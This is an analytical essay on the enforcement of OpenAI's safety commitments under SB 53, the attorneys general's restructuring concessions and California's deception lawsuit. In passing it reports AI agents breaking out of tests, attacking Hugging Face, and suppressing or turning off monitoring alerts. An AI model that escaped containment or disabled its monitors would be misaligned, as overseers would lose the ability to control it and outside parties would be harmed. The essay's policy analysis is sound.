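In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to serve as its framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI describes three tiers for rating how dangerous a model is.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times, when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the safety documents for these models neither assigned nor mentioned any tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its approach was still based on the older Preparedness Framework, under which it had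 rated the models, and that the new framework explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

The accusation is unproven, and the wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company a defence. OpenAI says there that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It promises to publish details of its assessments when it launches a model, but it doesn't quite promise to publish each tier.

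But SB 53 separately requires developers to summarise the results of any assessment they carry out under their frameworks. If OpenAI assessed these models for loss of control, it should have summarised what it found, whether or not it used a number. If it didn't assess them, it would have to explain why doing so was not appropriate or practicable. That would be hard to justify for Astra, which was released six weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken out of a test.

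The missing ratings matter least for hacking. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and the framework's description of that level closely matches the top tier in the newer document, so readers could work out the tier. They could not do this for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. OpenAI could settle much of the argument with little effort by publishing the ratings.

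The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking ability, and Gallagher reads the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that rating. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

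OpenAI may have described its original intention honestly. But a law that holds companies to their words gives them a reason to write vaguely and explain what they meant after someone accuses them. Although courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks.

### A binding framework that promises less

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework differs substantially from its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. OpenAI says the newer document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and that the company's practices sometimes go further.

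| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (binding under SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the highest level of danger | Stop development until suitable safeguards are ready | Don't release the model unless further measures reduce the risk enough |
| Outside experts | Work with them on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
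| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases" |
| Role of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations |
| Loss of control | No separate assessment, according to the Midas Project | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |

The third row of the table matters most after the events of July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. In such tests, the voluntary framework offers more protection than the binding one.

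SB 53 gives a company good reason to divide its promises in this way. The attorney general could sue over each specific promise in the binding document, while promises made elsewhere carry less legal risk. Since the law sets no minimum standard, a cautious lawyer would move the demanding promises out of the binding document. The division may also have a more ordinary cause, since OpenAI wrote the same document to satisfy a European code of practice.

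*Not For Private Gain* says the gap casts "serious doubt" on whether OpenAI is still committed to the stronger promises. The evidence doesn't justify that much doubt. In August OpenAI paused some work on Astra because of the Preparedness Framework, although nothing in the binding document clearly required it to. A company can take a voluntary rule seriously, and the newer framework does at least address loss of control.

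But the voluntary framework shows signs of neglect. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025. It had promised to review the framework's adequacy at least once a year, which it may have done without changing the text. It also said it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it rated Astra Critical without doing so, and the rewrite it had promised after the Hugging Face attack was still unfinished. If those promises had been in the binding document, California could have asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had broken them.

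SB 53 applies indirectly to OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. The law bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI risks violating it by claiming to have followed the framework when it knows it hasn't. But OpenAI can openly drop a promise from the framework without violating SB 53.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI gave up little by asking, since only legislators can act on the request and a stricter law would bind its competitors as well. Moving its own stronger promises into the binding framework now would be better evidence of a change of heart. That would need no legislation and would give the attorney general more to enforce.

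### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after obtaining 20 concessions. These officials helped set the terms, so OpenAI had less freedom to choose easy promises than it had under SB 53.

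The most important concession requires the corporation's directors, on questions of safety and security, to consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and can halt the release of a model. Outsiders can read the rule about directors, but they can't see what a director considered when voting.

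Three other concessions are easier to check, at least in part.

| Concession | Who can check it | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year, appoint a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board | Anyone, from the lists of directors | None named; two directors appointed in July joined both boards |
| Publish a report on progress towards the mission at least once a year | Anyone | None published, with the first due soon |
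| Give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Only partly, because the support agreement is private | No public sign of staff dedicated to helping the safety committee |

The deadline for the director was late October, and the first annual report was due around the same time. Not For Private Gain made its assessment in September, so it marked both as to be determined and can't show whether OpenAI met either date.

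The second director matters because the two boards are almost identical. In September, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only director on the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's. The others were supposed to oversee a company they also helped to run. Both directors who joined in July run businesses that are significant customers of OpenAI, which may give them further conflicts of interest.

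The staffing promise deserves more attention than it gets. The safety committee consists of part-time board members, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit has hired anyone to help them, although it has hired staff to make grants. After the Hugging Face attack, the committee would have had thousands of pages of technical records to examine. Not For Private Gain called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point, which is weaker than calling it a breach. OpenAI could answer by publishing how many people it has provided.

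The committee has used its powers at least occasionally. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked the company to delay a release, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said the company hadn't resisted. This is sworn evidence that the arrangement can slow a release, though he gave few details of when or why.

Of the 20 concessions, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on at least five and presumed it was complying with at least six more because nothing public suggested otherwise. The second group includes a promise that OpenAI's leaders will meet regularly with the attorneys general. The public doesn't know how often they meet or what they discuss, so the officials may be much better placed than other outsiders to judge whether OpenAI is keeping its word.

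Some groups think the concessions were too weak from the start, and could be dissatisfied even if OpenAI kept all 20 promises. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked California in May to revisit the deal, citing evidence from the Musk trial.

### Deception law and California's suit

A state can also challenge a safety promise under laws that long predate modern AI. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It covers a company's statement if it was likely to mislead people, whether or not the company called it a commitment or put it in a framework.

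California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September as part of an investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure conditions and under constant watch, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares.

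No court has made a finding on any of this. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major developer has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

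According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents to the public. Many of the others may have been minor, and OpenAI may have used a different definition in public. But OpenAI's own posts gave no total, so readers could not have learned from them that any incidents were missing.

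The subpoena produced less than that figure suggests. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered mostly with public material, its own blog posts, and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI may have legal grounds for withholding some records. For now, outsiders have a number from the state but no list that would let them judge how serious the incidents were.

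Boone also reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's October admission that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. This was a serious weakness because monitoring was one of the main promises in OpenAI's August correction, though OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing it.

The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the nonprofit and the corporation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. Counting 80 incidents would bring the penalties to $400,000, while counting one violation for each of a million customers who had seen a misleading assurance would bring them to $5 billion. These totals are only illustrations, but they show that the deception claim could in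 principle cost OpenAI far more than a breach of SB 53. An order to change its practices might matter even more, because OpenAI would then risk punishment by the court, as well as public disappointment, if it disobeyed.

Other officials are looking at OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the Hugging Face attack by a Senate subcommittee, several states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. An inquiry means officials are asking questions, so it is weaker evidence against a company than a complaint, which makes specific accusations that the company can answer.

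Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, not the testing of new models. The state's attorney general accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving people about the product's dangers, according to Fischer in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*.

Deception law applies much more readily to false statements of fact than to broken promises. A company misleads people if it says its tests are isolated when it knows they aren't, but it may have deceived nobody if it sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind. To show that the promise itself was deceptive, a prosecutor would normally need evidence that the company never meant to keep it, or kept advertising it after deciding to drop it. Anthropic's open withdrawal in February would therefore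 be a difficult target, while OpenAI's assurances about monitoring are a more natural one.

These lawsuits may also make future corrections less informative. Several facts in California's complaint, including the missed warnings and the agents' control of internal systems, match what OpenAI published about itself in August. Other developers may decide to publish less, much as a doctor may keep quiet about a mistake in a state without an apology law. SB 53 could reduce this effect by requiring public reports of more kinds of incident, so that developers would gain less by keeping quiet.

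President Trump called an accord that the AI industry reached in September 2026 "morally binding". A moral obligation may influence a company that cares about its reputation, but it gives nobody the power to demand records or impose a fine. If the accord is only morally binding, a signatory risks no more by breaking it than by breaking the White House commitments of 2023.
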